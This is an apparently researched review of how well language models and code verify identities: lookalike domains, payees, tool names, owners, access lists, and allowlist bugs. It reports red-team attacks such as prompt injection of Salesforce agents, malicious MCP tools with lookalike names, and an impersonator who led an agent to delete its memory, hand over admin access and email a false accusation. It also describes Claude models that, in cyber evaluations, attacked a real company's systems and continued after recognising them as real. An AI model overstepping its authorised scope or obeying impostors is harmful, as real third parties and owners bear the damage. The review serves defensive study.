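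One of Phi-4's remaining errors was a false alert on `duke-energy.com`, Duke Energy's genuine website. The name has the same form as a combosquatting domain, and training on spelling patterns cannot establish who owns it. An allowlist entry for the domain would settle the question.

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Zero-shot and Few-shot Phishing URL Detection* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested how well three older commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 Beta, classified full web addresses without any reference. When half of the 10,000 addresses were phishing links, the models were right between 87.5% and 89.1% of the time. With six labelled examples, this rose to between 90.5% and 94.1%. When phishing links are rare, false alerts can outnumber real ones even if the false alert rate is low.

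A later test used a more realistic sample of 1,000 addresses, only ten of which were phishing links. GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 91.7%, but the published scores imply that it found eight of the ten phishing links and wrongly flagged 81 genuine ones. About nine in ten of its alerts were therefore false. Grok 3 Beta did best, finding nine phishing links and raising 35 false alerts. Accuracy is a poor guide here, because a program that never raised an alert would have scored 99%.

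### When the attacker supplies both names

Comparing two domain names is useful only if one of them comes from a trusted source. Litvak (2026) demonstrated this with email in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, giving 11 models 2,000 synthetic messages under ten different system prompts (the standing instructions that define an assistant's role). The most successful prompts told the model to check whether the sender's domain matched the link's domain. With one of these prompts, GPT-4o-mini caught 93.7% of the phishing messages and blocked 3.8% of the legitimate ones.

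Comparing the sender's domain with the link's domain works against a criminal who links to a page on somebody else's service, because the two domains differ. It fails if the criminal registers one domain and uses it for both the sender's address and the link. On 73 such messages, the prompts based on matching domains lost up to half of their ability to detect phishing. Litvak examined longer explanations that models gave when they let these messages through, and 98% of those explanations were consistent with relying on the match, which the models had identified correctly.

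The choice of test messages also partly explains the low rate of false rejects. In 98.4% of the legitimate messages, the link had the same domain as the sender, but real companies often link to outside services for documents or meetings. False rejects rose sharply when Litvak tested legitimate messages in which the two domains differed.

The prompt could matter more than the choice of model. GPT-4o-mini let through less than 1% of the phishing messages when the system prompt emphasised security and 97% when it emphasised efficiency. A company could therefore weaken its protection just by asking an email assistant to be quick and helpful.

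### Visually identical Unicode characters

In *DomainLynx*, GPT-4o found nearly all of the names with visually similar characters but missed more of the ordinary misspellings. Tokenization may help explain the difference. Many letters in Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, look alike on a screen, but the Cyrillic "а" and the Latin "a" normally produce different tokens.

Models can also understand text containing these substitutions without mentioning them. In *The new DDoS*, the developer paultendo replaced words in contracts with versions made from lookalike characters, including "not", whose loss would reverse a clause's meaning. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 interpreted all the critical words correctly in every run. When asked to review the contract, GPT-5.2 never mentioned the strange characters, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned them in four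 of five runs. When paultendo asked directly about signs of manipulation, both models found the substitutions every time.

GPT-5.2 had the information it needed but didn't report it during the review. Silently correcting text this way is useful when reading a contract but dangerous when reading a domain name. However, the experiment used whole documents with many altered words, while a deceptive domain needs only one altered letter, so the detection rates may not apply to domains.

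*Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that popular models recognise many lookalike characters and treat them as the originals, but fail on others that people can read easily. Gemini, for example, could not identify a variant of the digit 7.

Other lookalikes use no unusual characters. In many fonts, "rn" resembles "m", so `rnicrosoft.com` can pass for `microsoft.com`. In *BEYONDGLYPH*, Miao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this and four other disguises, including invisible characters that change the order of displayed text. Each of the 13 AI systems with web access they tested, including ChatGPT, would fetch at least some of the deceptive domains without a warning.

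The researchers counted a system as vulnerable if it fetched the page without an explicit warning. A program that retrieves web pages will normally fetch any valid address, so this result doesn't show that the models mistook the names for the originals. Miao and colleagues attribute the problem to the software that retrieves the pages, and recommend checking addresses there instead of retraining the models. Unicode can cause problems for that check too, depending on how the code converts names before comparing them.

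### Newer models doing whole tasks

Two studies from late 2026 test more recent models, but neither tests name comparison on its own. In *CredLeakBench*, Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues (2026) gave agents passwords and other data for 15 fictional services and recorded whether the agents submitted any of it to a phishing site. The seven models included Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6-luna and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The phishing sites used eight kinds of deception, including one-character misspellings, different domain endings, visually similar letters and misleading subdomains.

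All seven models leaked information, both when a user asked them to log in and when they were only sorting an inbox. The services are fictional, so the models can't have learned their official domains in training. Some prompts supplied those domains along with instructions to verify the address. With these prompts, most models leaked less and completed more genuine logins when a user had asked them to log in. The domain and the instructions always came together, so the study can't show how much each contributed.

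An agent that checked only the domain name would have sent the password in two of the eight kinds of deception in this test. In those two, the domain was correct, but the connection was unencrypted or had produced a certificate warning.

*ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 363 reported scam websites and gave agents ordinary tasks on them, such as buying a product or booking a rental. The six models tested included Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3. The agents completed the harmful final step on 11% to 35% of the sites. When asked whether a site was legitimate or a scam, the same models recognised 88% to 100% of the scams and mistook at most 9% of the legitimate sites for scams.

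DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the largest difference, falling for 35% of the scams during tasks but recognising 98% when asked. The warning signs on these sites were suspicious terms and requests, not misspelled names, so the figures aren't error rates for an identity check. But they suggest that asking a model "is this domain the approved one?" may overestimate how reliably it will check the domain during another task. Nobody seems to have published a direct measurement of this for current frontier models.

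### Error rates side by side

In this table, a false accept means letting through a lookalike, a malicious link or a scam, and a false reject means blocking something genuine. The tests differ too much for the rows to serve as a ranking.

| Task | Reference supplied | Models | False accepts | False rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag a basic imitation (Chiba and colleagues, *ClaimMirage*) | Brand and official domain | Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0% |
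| The same, with a denial of risk inside the registrable domain | Brand and official domain | Llama 3.3 70B | 55.2% | 0% |
| The same, with a denial of risk inside the registrable domain | Brand and official domain | Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 0% |
| Rate a disguised malicious link (Kong and colleagues, *MalURLBench*) | None | 12 models, up to 2025 | 32.9–99.9% | Not reported |
| Accept or refuse a misspelling of `google.com` (Kong and colleagues, *Web Fraud Attacks*) | None | GPT-4o-mini, one setup | 80–90% | Not reported |
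| Find lookalike domains (Chiba and colleagues, *DomainLynx*) | Similar popular domains | GPT-4o | 3.8% | Not tested |
| Classify misspelled and genuine domains (Welch) | None | Phi-4 14B, specially trained | 2% of all answers wrong, both errors combined | Included at left |
| Classify web addresses, half of them phishing (Hasan and BusiReddyGari) | None | GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3 Beta | 12–19% | 3–13% |
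| Block phishing emails, best result for one model (Litvak) | Only the sender's own domain | GPT-4o-mini | 6.3% | 3.8% |
| Complete a task on a website that may be a scam (Wu and colleagues) | None | Six models from 2026 | 11–35% | 0–6% of genuine tasks not completed |

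## Do models recognise the right payee, tool, person or target?

Models make mistakes with payees, tools, people and targets, but few of the published mistakes clearly come from misreading a name. More often, the model reads the name correctly but connects it to the wrong party, or identifies the right party but breaks the rule anyway.

A model makes a spelling error when it accepts a string that differs from the approved one, such as a wallet address with different characters in the middle. It makes a reference error when it is wrong about who or what a correctly spelled name refers to, such as when it treats a stranger who joins a chat under the owner's name as the owner. Comparing every character prevents only spelling errors, because in a reference error the names already match.

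### Payees

*Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) compared several ways of checking a cryptocurrency transaction just before an AI agent's wallet signs it. One was an LLM judge, Claude Opus 5.5, which received the user's task and a readable version of the transaction, with labels on the addresses that a wallet would recognise. Another was an allowlist of recipients, contracts and permitted functions. Ghosh ran the transactions on a simulated blockchain and measured harm by whether money reached the attacker.

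In one group of attacks, the agent proposed five payments to lookalike addresses, a trick used in tens of millions of poisoning attempts on Ethereum. The judge stopped three of the payments, and the list stopped all five.

The judge may not have confused the two addresses, though, because it also stopped only three of five invoice payments to the attacker's ordinary address. The resemblance therefore gave the attacker no measurable advantage, just as `goegle.com` worked no better against GPT-4o-mini than an unrelated domain. The judge may have overlooked the recipient or assumed that the invoice justified a new address.

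The table shows how many of five decisions were correct in each group where the judge and the list had different results. A pool is a contract that holds two currencies and lets people trade one for the other. A bridge is a service that moves assets between blockchains.

| Transaction | Correct decision | Judge | Judge with simulation | Allowlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice payment to the attacker's ordinary address | Refuse | 3 | 3 | 5 |
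| Payment to a lookalike address | Refuse | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Deposit into a fake bridge | Refuse | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Trade in a fake pool | Refuse | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Trade exposed to a sandwich attack | Refuse | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Trade in an honest pool missing from the list | Allow | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Large, costly trade in a small honest pool | Allow | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Harmless trade with no minimum return | Allow | 0 | 4 | 5 |

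Across 60 attacks and 60 honest scenarios, the judge stopped 35 attacks (58.3%) and allowed 51 honest scenarios (85%). Ghosh's results by group imply that the list stopped 50 attacks and allowed 50 honest scenarios (83.3% of each). The list's published rate for stopping attacks is lower (71.4%) because it covers a larger set of 140 attacks, and the judge was tested on only some of those. Ghosh's own guard, which limits what the wallet can lose when the transaction executes, stopped 56 of the 60 attacks.

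These totals depend heavily on which attacks Ghosh included. Most sent money to an unfamiliar contract or address, which an allowlist refuses automatically. In the larger set, all 40 attacks that the allowlist missed used contracts on the list.

Sandwich attacks were the only group in which the judge stopped more harm than the list. In a sandwich attack, someone spots a pending trade, buys first to push up the price, and sells straight after the victim's trade, at the victim's expense. The victim trades with the correct, approved pool, so checking its identity doesn't help. The judge refused these trades because they set no minimum for what the wallet should receive.

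However, it also refused all five harmless trades that set no minimum, so it may have succeeded by applying a blanket rule, which ordinary code could do just as well. When it also received a simulation of each transaction's effects, it stopped four of the five sandwich attacks and allowed four of the five harmless trades.

The list blocked every honest trade in the two groups that used a pool not on it. In the larger set, that was 20 of 120 honest scenarios. Such blocks inconvenience a trading agent that needs many pools more than an agent that pays the same few suppliers.

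The fake bridge is a clearer case of a reference error. Depositing into it takes the same steps as depositing into a real bridge, and there is no misspelling to find. The judge allowed all five deposits, with or without the simulation. The list blocked them because it didn't contain the contract, but it would also have blocked a genuine bridge that nobody had added.

An address can also stay the same while the code behind it changes. In another group of attacks, a pool's administrator replaced its code between the check and the trade. The judge stopped three of five such trades without the simulation and none with it, because the simulation had run on the earlier, harmless code. The list stopped them only because this pool wasn't on it. Ghosh points out that an approved contract with replaceable code would be just as dangerous.

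### What five cases can support

Five cases are enough to show that Claude Opus 5.5 can approve a payment to a lookalike address, but too few to estimate how often it does. It stopped three of the five, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. If the judge and the list were equally reliable and two of the ten payments got through, there would be a 22% chance that both mistakes were the judge's.

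Ghosh's result for the list doesn't depend on sample size in the same way, because code that compares whole addresses will refuse any address missing from the list.

The lookalike and invoice payments together give four wrong approvals in ten. If the cases were independent, the true rate could be as low as about 12%, which would still be far too high for payments. But the cases are not fully independent, because Ghosh created the variants in each group by changing amounts at random, and the attackers' accounts include only one lookalike address. The five cases therefore provide little evidence about other lookalikes, such as addresses that match the original in more places.

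The judge also received about 48 transactions at a time and was told to consider each one separately. An LLM judge in a live wallet would normally receive them one by one, which could make it more or less accurate. The different verdicts on such similar payments are still a concern, because an attacker can keep submitting variations until the judge approves one.

### Agents that ignored a false invoice

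In a separate trial, Ghosh gave Claude Opus 5.5 and a smaller Claude Haiku model control of a wallet and had each attempt ten tasks. Six tasks contained hostile text, including a false invoice with a poisoned address. Both models ignored the invoice.

This result is encouraging, but each model was tested on the invoice only once. Ghosh had told the agents that the blockchain was a local research test, which may have made them more careful. The agents' task also differed from the judge's, because they had to decide whether to act on the invoice at all, whereas the judge received a payment that an agent had already proposed.

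In this small trial, both agents avoided paying a lookalike address but proposed depositing money into a fake bridge they had found in documentation. They had copied the bridge's address correctly, so comparing it with the documentation would have shown a match and not revealed the mistake, as with the unclaimed package names in llms.txt files.

### Tools with almost the same name

Agents often choose between tools by reading their names and descriptions. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, lets an agent discover tools on outside servers and adds their names and descriptions to the model's prompt. Anyone who runs such a server can choose its tools' names.

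In a name collision, an attacker gives a malicious tool a name similar to a trusted tool's. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this by copying real tools and adding `_v1` to their names. For example, an agent asked for information about a medical paper would find two tools with identical descriptions, `get_pubmed_article_metadata` and `get_pubmed_article_metadata_v1`.

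The published results don't show how often agents chose the copy. Zhang and colleagues combined the name collision with a second trick, in which the copy returns a false error message containing a harmful instruction. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent chose the copy and then carried out the instruction. They also tested the false error alone, with no trusted version of the tool available.

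| Model | False error alone | Name collision and false error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 25.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.0% | 12.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 85.3% | 13.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.9% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.9% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.2% | 16.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.1% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 66.6% | 35.0% |
| Average | 39.2% | 14.6% |

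GPT-5's score of zero doesn't show that it recognised the trusted tool. It almost never obeyed the false error even when the malicious tool was the only one available, so it could have chosen the malicious copy every time and still scored close to zero.

Dividing the second rate by the first gives a rough estimate of how often the other models chose the copy. The result is about 16% for DeepSeek-V3.1, 23% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 53% for Qwen3 8B. An agent choosing at random between the two tools would pick the copy half the time, so DeepSeek and Claude seem to have chosen the original more often than chance would predict. For Llama 3.1 70B, the method gives slightly more than 100%, an impossible result that probably reflects chance differences between the two sets of trials.

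The agent may have chosen the copy without misreading its name. The user asked for information and didn't name an approved tool, so the agent had nothing to compare the two names with. The ending `_v1` is also a common version label for genuine tools. To test exact identity, researchers would need to tell the agent to use only `get_pubmed_article_metadata` and then count calls to any other tool.

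In another version of the attack, Zhang and colleagues kept the false error but added "This is the best tool in the world" to the malicious tool's description. The average success rate was 30.4%, about twice the rate for name collisions. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate rose from 13.8% to 55%. An attacker who can write a persuasive description may therefore have little need for a lookalike name. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current agents.

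### A copied display name

People's names are weaker identifiers than tool names or wallet addresses, because many people can use the same name. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers interacted with a group of agents for two weeks and tried to make them fail. The agents used email and the chat service Discord, and each had an owner with authority over it.

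In the eighth case, a researcher tried to impersonate the owner of an agent called Ash, which ran on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. The attempt went as follows:

1. The researcher repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other people. Ash refused and referred such requests to its owner, Chris.
2. The researcher changed their display name to "Chris" and asked again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the Discord user ID had not changed and refused again.
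3. The researcher kept the false name and opened a new private channel. Ash accepted the researcher as its owner.

In the new channel, Ash followed instructions to delete the files that held its memory and settings, and to transfer administrative access. According to Shapira and colleagues, Ash complied this time because it could not access the earlier conversation or its own suspicions, so it relied mainly on the display name and the tone of the messages.

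This was a reference error. The display name matched the owner's exactly, so a program that compared the two would also have accepted it. Ash had caught the impostor earlier by using the Discord user ID, which stays the same when someone changes their display name. But Ash had learned that the ID belonged to the researcher from one conversation, and it lost this information when the conversation moved.

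Shapira and colleagues propose putting the owner's permanent user ID in the agent's standing instructions, so it is available in every channel. They note that this works only within Discord, and that an agent used across several services may not have a stable ID to rely on. The proposal also leaves the model to compare the IDs itself.

One agent's behaviour isn't enough to estimate an error rate, and the study was designed to find weaknesses, not measure how common they are. But the trick worked more than once. In a later test, a researcher impersonated Chris in the same way and told Ash to spread an invented accusation against a named person, and Ash emailed the accusation to its contacts.

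### Written lists of authorised people

A model given an explicit list of names won't necessarily follow it. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* with 26 models guarding restricted information, such as salary records. The prompt listed the authorised users and described everyone else as unauthorised. Several simulated users then talked to the model for up to ten rounds. In some conversations, unauthorised users pressed for an urgent answer, falsely claimed to have permission or used role-play.

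The researchers measured how many unauthorised users the model kept out and how many authorised users received what they had asked for. Subtracting these scores from 100% gives approximate rates of false accepts and false rejects:

| Model | Unauthorised users let in | Authorised users not served |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0% | 38.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.1% | 39.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.4% | 26.1% |
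| GLM-5.3 | 1.9% | 7.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.9% | 15.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.7% | 2.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol almost never let in an unauthorised user, but it failed to serve about four in ten authorised users. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did nearly the opposite. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 had the best balance, but it still let in one unauthorised user in 50, which would be unacceptable for most salary databases. The last column slightly overstates identity mistakes because it also counts answers that left out part of the requested information.

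Code that checked each name against the list would make neither error, provided the names were authentic. Difficulty matching names probably didn't cause the models' errors, because the attackers relied on persuasion and false claims rather than on names resembling those on the list.

A control experiment by Yang and colleagues supports this reading. They kept the list and the attack the same but removed the other speakers. GPT-5.2 then served 99.5% of authorised users, up from 60.3%, which suggests that it could easily find their names on the list. But its protection against unauthorised users fell from 100% to 68.1% when an attacker was the only person talking. The names were as easy to compare as before, so the presence of other people must have affected how the model applied the list.

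Models also followed the rule less reliably in longer conversations. Claude Sonnet 5 let in 0.3% of unauthorised users in the first round and 8.9% by the tenth. For a company, the share of conversations with at least one leak may matter more than the share of users let in. A more detailed analysis of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found at least one leak in 36% of conversations.

In one transcript, Claude 3.5 Haiku told an unauthorised user that it could not grant access and then revealed a secret session ID from the restricted material. It had correctly identified the user as unauthorised, so comparing names more accurately would not have helped. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the rule as a ban on opening the database, not on disclosing its contents.

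A false claim of permission is one example of a more general problem with leaving access decisions to a model. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, argue that context can inform an access decision without granting authority. An urgent tone or a plausible explanation may help a model understand a request, but neither adds a name to the approved list. The model receives the list, the request and the explanation as text in the same prompt, so it has to distinguish the text that grants access from the text that only informs the decision.

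### Roles instead of names

Many organisations grant access by role, so anyone in human resources, for example, can open a personnel file. The model then has to work out what the role permits as well as who holds it.

Near matches are harder here too. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) reports on models trained to accept or reject requests according to the user's role. The models rejected random or external roles almost every time, but even those trained with the better methods caught only about 70% of subtler mismatches and had difficulty telling closely related roles apart. These mistakes concern meaning, since job titles with very different spellings can carry similar permissions.

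A model may also rely on assumptions about who is usually in charge. In a separate test of conflicting instructions, Yang and colleagues gave each user a numerical authority level and a job title. In one version, the user with the most junior title had the highest authority level, and the prompt explained that titles didn't determine authority. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 70.3% to 63.6%, while the three other models tested scored about the same in both versions.

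A separate check can reduce these errors. In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) had models write database queries for users whose roles determined which tables and columns they could read. Fewer forbidden queries got through when a second step compared each query with the access rules. Training the models on the rules gave a better balance between security and usefulness.

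### A fictional company with a real namesake

In the most serious published case of mistaken identity, a fictional company's name matched a real domain. Irregular, which tests AI models for security risks, had built an exercise in which a model attacks the fictional company inside a simulated network. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, its engineers normally check for such overlaps but missed this one because the domain was not widely known.

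The model's instructions included the company's name and the internal addresses of the simulated target. Most runs stayed inside the simulation. In a handful, models acted against the real domain, which they could reach because the test environment had internet access by mistake. In one run, a model also went to a different site with a somewhat similar name.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six, across three incidents, in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Four of the six runs, all with Claude Opus 4.7, involved the shared name. Irregular's account, which covers models from several of its customers, reports such incidents in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations.

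Neither figure measures how often a model confuses a fictional company with its namesake. Anthropic's 141,006 runs include many other exercises, and Irregular's figure isn't specific to this exercise either. Calculating the rate would require the number of runs that used this company name and had internet access, which neither Anthropic nor Irregular has published.

Anthropic's explanation starts with the prompt, which falsely described the environment as a simulation without internet access. In the four runs, Claude had trouble reaching the simulated target and then found that it could reach the real company. It treated anything it could reach as part of the exercise, and the matching name made the real company look like the assigned target. The prompt also set no limits on where Claude could search. Anthropic thinks that clearly stating which systems were in scope would probably have kept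 Claude off the internet.

This explains why Claude chose the wrong target better than why it continued. In all four runs, Claude eventually recognised that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Claude continued despite evidence against its first assumption, so by then the problem was no longer just mistaken identity.

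A newer internal model did stop in a different incident, after identifying its target as real and unconnected to the exercise. This is hopeful, but it comes from one run of another scenario, and Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from the comparison.

Claude made a reference error when it acted on the real domain. It had the right name but applied it to the wrong target, and comparing the name with the domain would have supported that choice. The internal addresses were better identifiers because they specified a location in the test network, while the name could belong to many companies. The visit to the similarly named site might have involved a spelling error, but Irregular doesn't give the two names or explain why the model went there.

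Irregular found that the incidents usually happened late in a simulation, often after hundreds of turns, so a short test of whether the model knew its target could have missed the problem. Someone can also register a domain matching the fictional name after the engineers have chosen it, so Irregular now recommends checking for new overlaps before every run.

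## How can an exact check in code go wrong?

A badly written check in code gives the same wrong answer every time it gets the same input. Anthropic's Claude Code had such a check in WebFetch, its tool for retrieving web pages. WebFetch could open certain trusted domains, such as docs.python.org and modelcontextprotocol.io, without asking the user. Before version 1.0.111, Claude Code treated a domain as trusted if its name started with an approved one. NVD's *CVE-2026-24052 Detail*, the entry for this flaw in the US government's vulnerability database, gives modelcontextprotocol.io.example.com as a name that would pass. Here example.com stands for an attacker's domain, and its owner can put any labels in front of it. An agent could then have sent data to the attacker without the user's consent. GitHub scored the flaw 7.1 out of 10 for severity.

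In simplified form, the faulty test was:

```
for name in approved:
    if host starts with name: allow
```

The right-hand end of a domain decides who controls it, so this test looked at the end that an attacker can fill in freely. Looking at the other end isn't enough either, because `notexample.com` ends with `example.com`. A correct check compares whole labels, the pieces between the dots:

```
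url = parse(link)
if parsing failed: refuse
host = canonical(url.host)
labels = split host at each dot
for name in approved:
    if labels == (split name at each dot): allow
refuse
```

This version accepts only the approved names themselves. To accept their subdomains too, the program compares only the last labels of the hostname, as many as the approved name has. Both versions reject `modelcontextprotocol.io.example.com` because its last two labels are `example` and `com`.

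### Extracting the host

An exact check can compare text correctly but be given the wrong text. Browser Use, an open-source tool that lets language models operate a web browser, has a setting that limits the agent to a list of domains. Its code compared whole labels properly, but researchers at ARIMLABS.AI found that an attacker could get past it with the user part of a link, the optional login name and password before the "@". OSV's *PYSEC-2026-300* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, shows the code and a link, `https://example.com:pass@localhost:8080`, that gets past it when only example.com is on the list.

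1. The code takes everything between the double slash and the next slash, which is `example.com:pass@localhost:8080`.
2. To remove the port number, it keeps only the text before the first colon. This leaves `example.com`.
3. That name is on the list, so the code allows the link.
4. The browser treats everything before the "@" as login details and connects to `localhost`, the user's own machine.

The trick works only because the login details contain a colon. Without a password, the link would be `https://example.com@localhost:8080`, and the code would extract `example.com@localhost`, which is not on the list. A programmer who had tested only this simplest "@" trick would have seen the check reject it correctly.

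The flaw described in OSV's *GHSA-x39x-9qw5-ghrf* (2025) arose because the code did part of the address parsing itself. Berners-Lee's standard for web addresses separates the user part from the host, and Python's standard library can return the host alone. The advisory rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10, and the developers fixed it in version 0.1.45.

The same function also allowed every address if the list of allowed domains was empty. That is reasonable if an empty list means that nobody has set a restriction, but an administrator might empty the list to block everything.

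### Letter case, dots and Unicode

After extracting the host, the program converts it to canonical form. The table shows what should happen to five names when the approved domain is `example.com`.

| Host in the link | Canonical form | Match? |
|---|---|---|
| `EXAMPLE.com` | `example.com` | Yes |
| `example.com.` | `example.com` | Yes |
| `example.com` in full-width letters | `example.com` | Yes |
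| `example.com` with a Cyrillic "а" | `xn--exmple-4nf.com` | No |
| `exampel.com` | `exampel.com` | No |

The domain name system ignores the case of English letters, so the program can safely lowercase the host. It shouldn't lowercase the whole address, because the path after the host is case-sensitive by default, and `/Install.sh` and `/install.sh` may be different files. A final dot marks a domain name as complete. Thaler notes that most software treats names with and without the dot as equal, but that problems can arise if two parts of a system treat them differently. On an allowlist, failing to ignore the host's case or final dot only causes false rejects.

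Names with non-English characters need another step. Unicode Technical Standard 46 describes how software should prepare them for lookup. The software first normalizes the characters, as some tokenizers do, so full-width letters become ordinary ones. If a label still has non-English characters, the software encodes it in Punycode, which uses only English letters, digits and hyphens, and marks it with `xn--`. The Cyrillic lookalike in the table therefore ends up with a clearly different name.

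Programs need to use the same version of these rules. The standard's older "transitional" option turned the German "ß" into "ss", but current browsers keep it, so some older software treats `faß.de` and `fass.de` as the same name while browsers treat them as separately registered domains.

Unicode Technical Standard 39 defines a "skeleton" for any string by replacing characters that look alike with a single representative. `paypal` and `paypa1` have the same skeleton, as do `microsoft` and `rnicrosoft`. Skeletons are useful for warning someone that a new name resembles a familiar one, but programmers can easily misuse them. A program that used the skeleton as its canonical form would approve lookalikes, and the standard warns against using it that way. Thaler makes the broader point that software can produce false matches when it tries to generate spellings that people consider equivalent,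 such as "color" and "colour".

Thaler also describes how Java's URL comparison treated two host names as equal if they led to the same IP address, instead of comparing the names themselves. Unrelated websites often share a server and its IP address, so a program could accept an unapproved site as the approved one. The result could also change with the reader's location or the load on the server, so this kind of check isn't deterministic.

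### Wildcards over shared domains

Many allowlists accept patterns such as `*.example.com`, where the asterisk stands for any subdomain, but no single standard defines how allowlists should interpret them. In the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, the asterisk covers exactly one label, so `*.example.com` matches `help.example.com` but not `a.help.example.com` or `example.com`. Browser Use accepts all three for the same pattern, according to a copy of its tests that Glama hosts. An administrator who assumes the certificate rule would approve more domains than intended.

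A wildcard pattern is dangerous when strangers can create subdomains that match it. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) gives the example of a developer who approves `*.amazonaws.com` so that an agent can reach one Amazon storage folder. Any Amazon customer can create a folder at a matching address, such as `attacker.s3.amazonaws.com`. Microsoft's cloud has the same problem with `*.blob.core.windows.net` and `*.cloudapp.azure.com`. PromptArmor advises approving only the exact address the agent needs.

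Software can catch some of these patterns. The Public Suffix List, which browsers use to find the registrable domain, also includes many cloud services that give customers their own subdomains. A program could refuse any wildcard directly before a suffix on that list, but the list depends on companies registering their services and will never be complete.

### Redirects and disagreements between programs

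A website can respond to a request by redirecting the visitor to another address. The HTTP standard allows software to follow redirects automatically, and most software does. Suppose the approved site has a page at `example.com/out` that forwards visitors to whatever address follows `to=` in the link. If the link is `example.com/out?to=exampel.com`, the check correctly finds that its host is `example.com`, but the agent ends up at `exampel.com`. To prevent this, the program that fetches pages has to check the new address in each redirect before following it.

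A check can also follow its own rules correctly and still fail because the program that opens the address uses different ones. Berners-Lee's standard describes well-formed addresses. Browsers follow a newer standard from the WHATWG, a group led by browser makers, that also defines how to repair many malformed ones. Two programs can therefore extract different hosts from the same malformed address, and an attacker can look for such addresses.

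Thaler illustrates the danger with two companies that share user accounts. The first treats a "#" and anything after it as part of an account name, while the second ignores them. A dishonest employee asks the first company for an account under a colleague's name followed by "#" and an extra word. The first company treats this as a new account and issues a pass for it. The second company drops the ending and lets the employee into the colleague's account. Each company applied its own rule consistently, and neither would have found a bug by testing only its own software.

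The usual defence is to parse the address only once. After the check, the program builds a clean address from the parts it approved and passes that on instead of the original text. It can also refuse malformed addresses, though this will block some that should have been allowed.

### When the comparison is right and the answer is wrong

An exact check against an allowlist will enforce any mistake in the list, whether an entry was wrong when someone added it or has become wrong since. For example, every attack that Ghosh's allowlist missed in the wallet tests used a contract that was on the list.

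#### An approved name changes hands

In 2025, the security company Noma showed that an attacker could make Salesforce's AI agents leak sensitive data by hiding instructions in an enquiry form. The data had to go to a domain that Salesforce's security policy permitted. One permitted domain, `my-salesforce-cms.com`, "had expired and become available for purchase", according to Noma as quoted by Salesforce Ben, so anyone who bought it would have owned an approved destination.

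Salesforce recovered the expired domain and began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for its agents' output (The Hacker News, 2025). Recovering the domain mattered as much as enforcing the list, because even a strictly enforced list that still included the domain would have let the agents send data to its new owner.

Names on code-hosting services can change hands even more easily. The npm registry's Trusted Publishing feature lets a program on GitHub release new versions of a package without a stored password. Under npm's instructions, the maintainer entered the names of the GitHub account and repository (the project's storage area) and the filename of the publishing program. A stranger could copy all three. GitHub also gives every repository and owner a permanent numeric ID that survives renaming, and it includes both IDs in the signed token that npm receives. However, npm did not check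 these IDs until a repository had published successfully once.

Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, describes how researchers at Bloom Security exploited this, using only packages and repositories they controlled:

1. A maintainer authorises a repository to publish a package but has not yet published from it.
2. The maintainer renames, transfers or deletes the repository, which frees its old name.
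3. An attacker creates a repository under the old name and adds a publishing program with the expected filename.
4. GitHub issues a genuine token to the attacker's repository. npm compares the names, finds a match and lets the attacker publish a new version of the maintainer's package.

Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, with a combined total of over a million downloads a month. That averages only several hundred downloads per package, but npm can run a package's installation script automatically on every machine that installs it. GitHub permanently retires some popular repository names when their owner's account disappears, and Bloom says it counted only names that someone could claim. Nobody knows whether criminals used the flaw. According to Adebayo (2026), in *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks*, Bloom stopped a customer's AI agent from installing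 one of the affected packages, but that package, though exposed, may not have been hijacked.

GitHub, which owns npm, announced a fix on 2 October 2026, almost four months after Bloom's report. An authorisation now expires after 48 hours unless the repository publishes successfully in that time. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) reports that the first successful publication ties the authorisation to what npm's documentation calls the "repository's immutable identity". A matching name alone can still pass the check, but only for two days instead of indefinitely.

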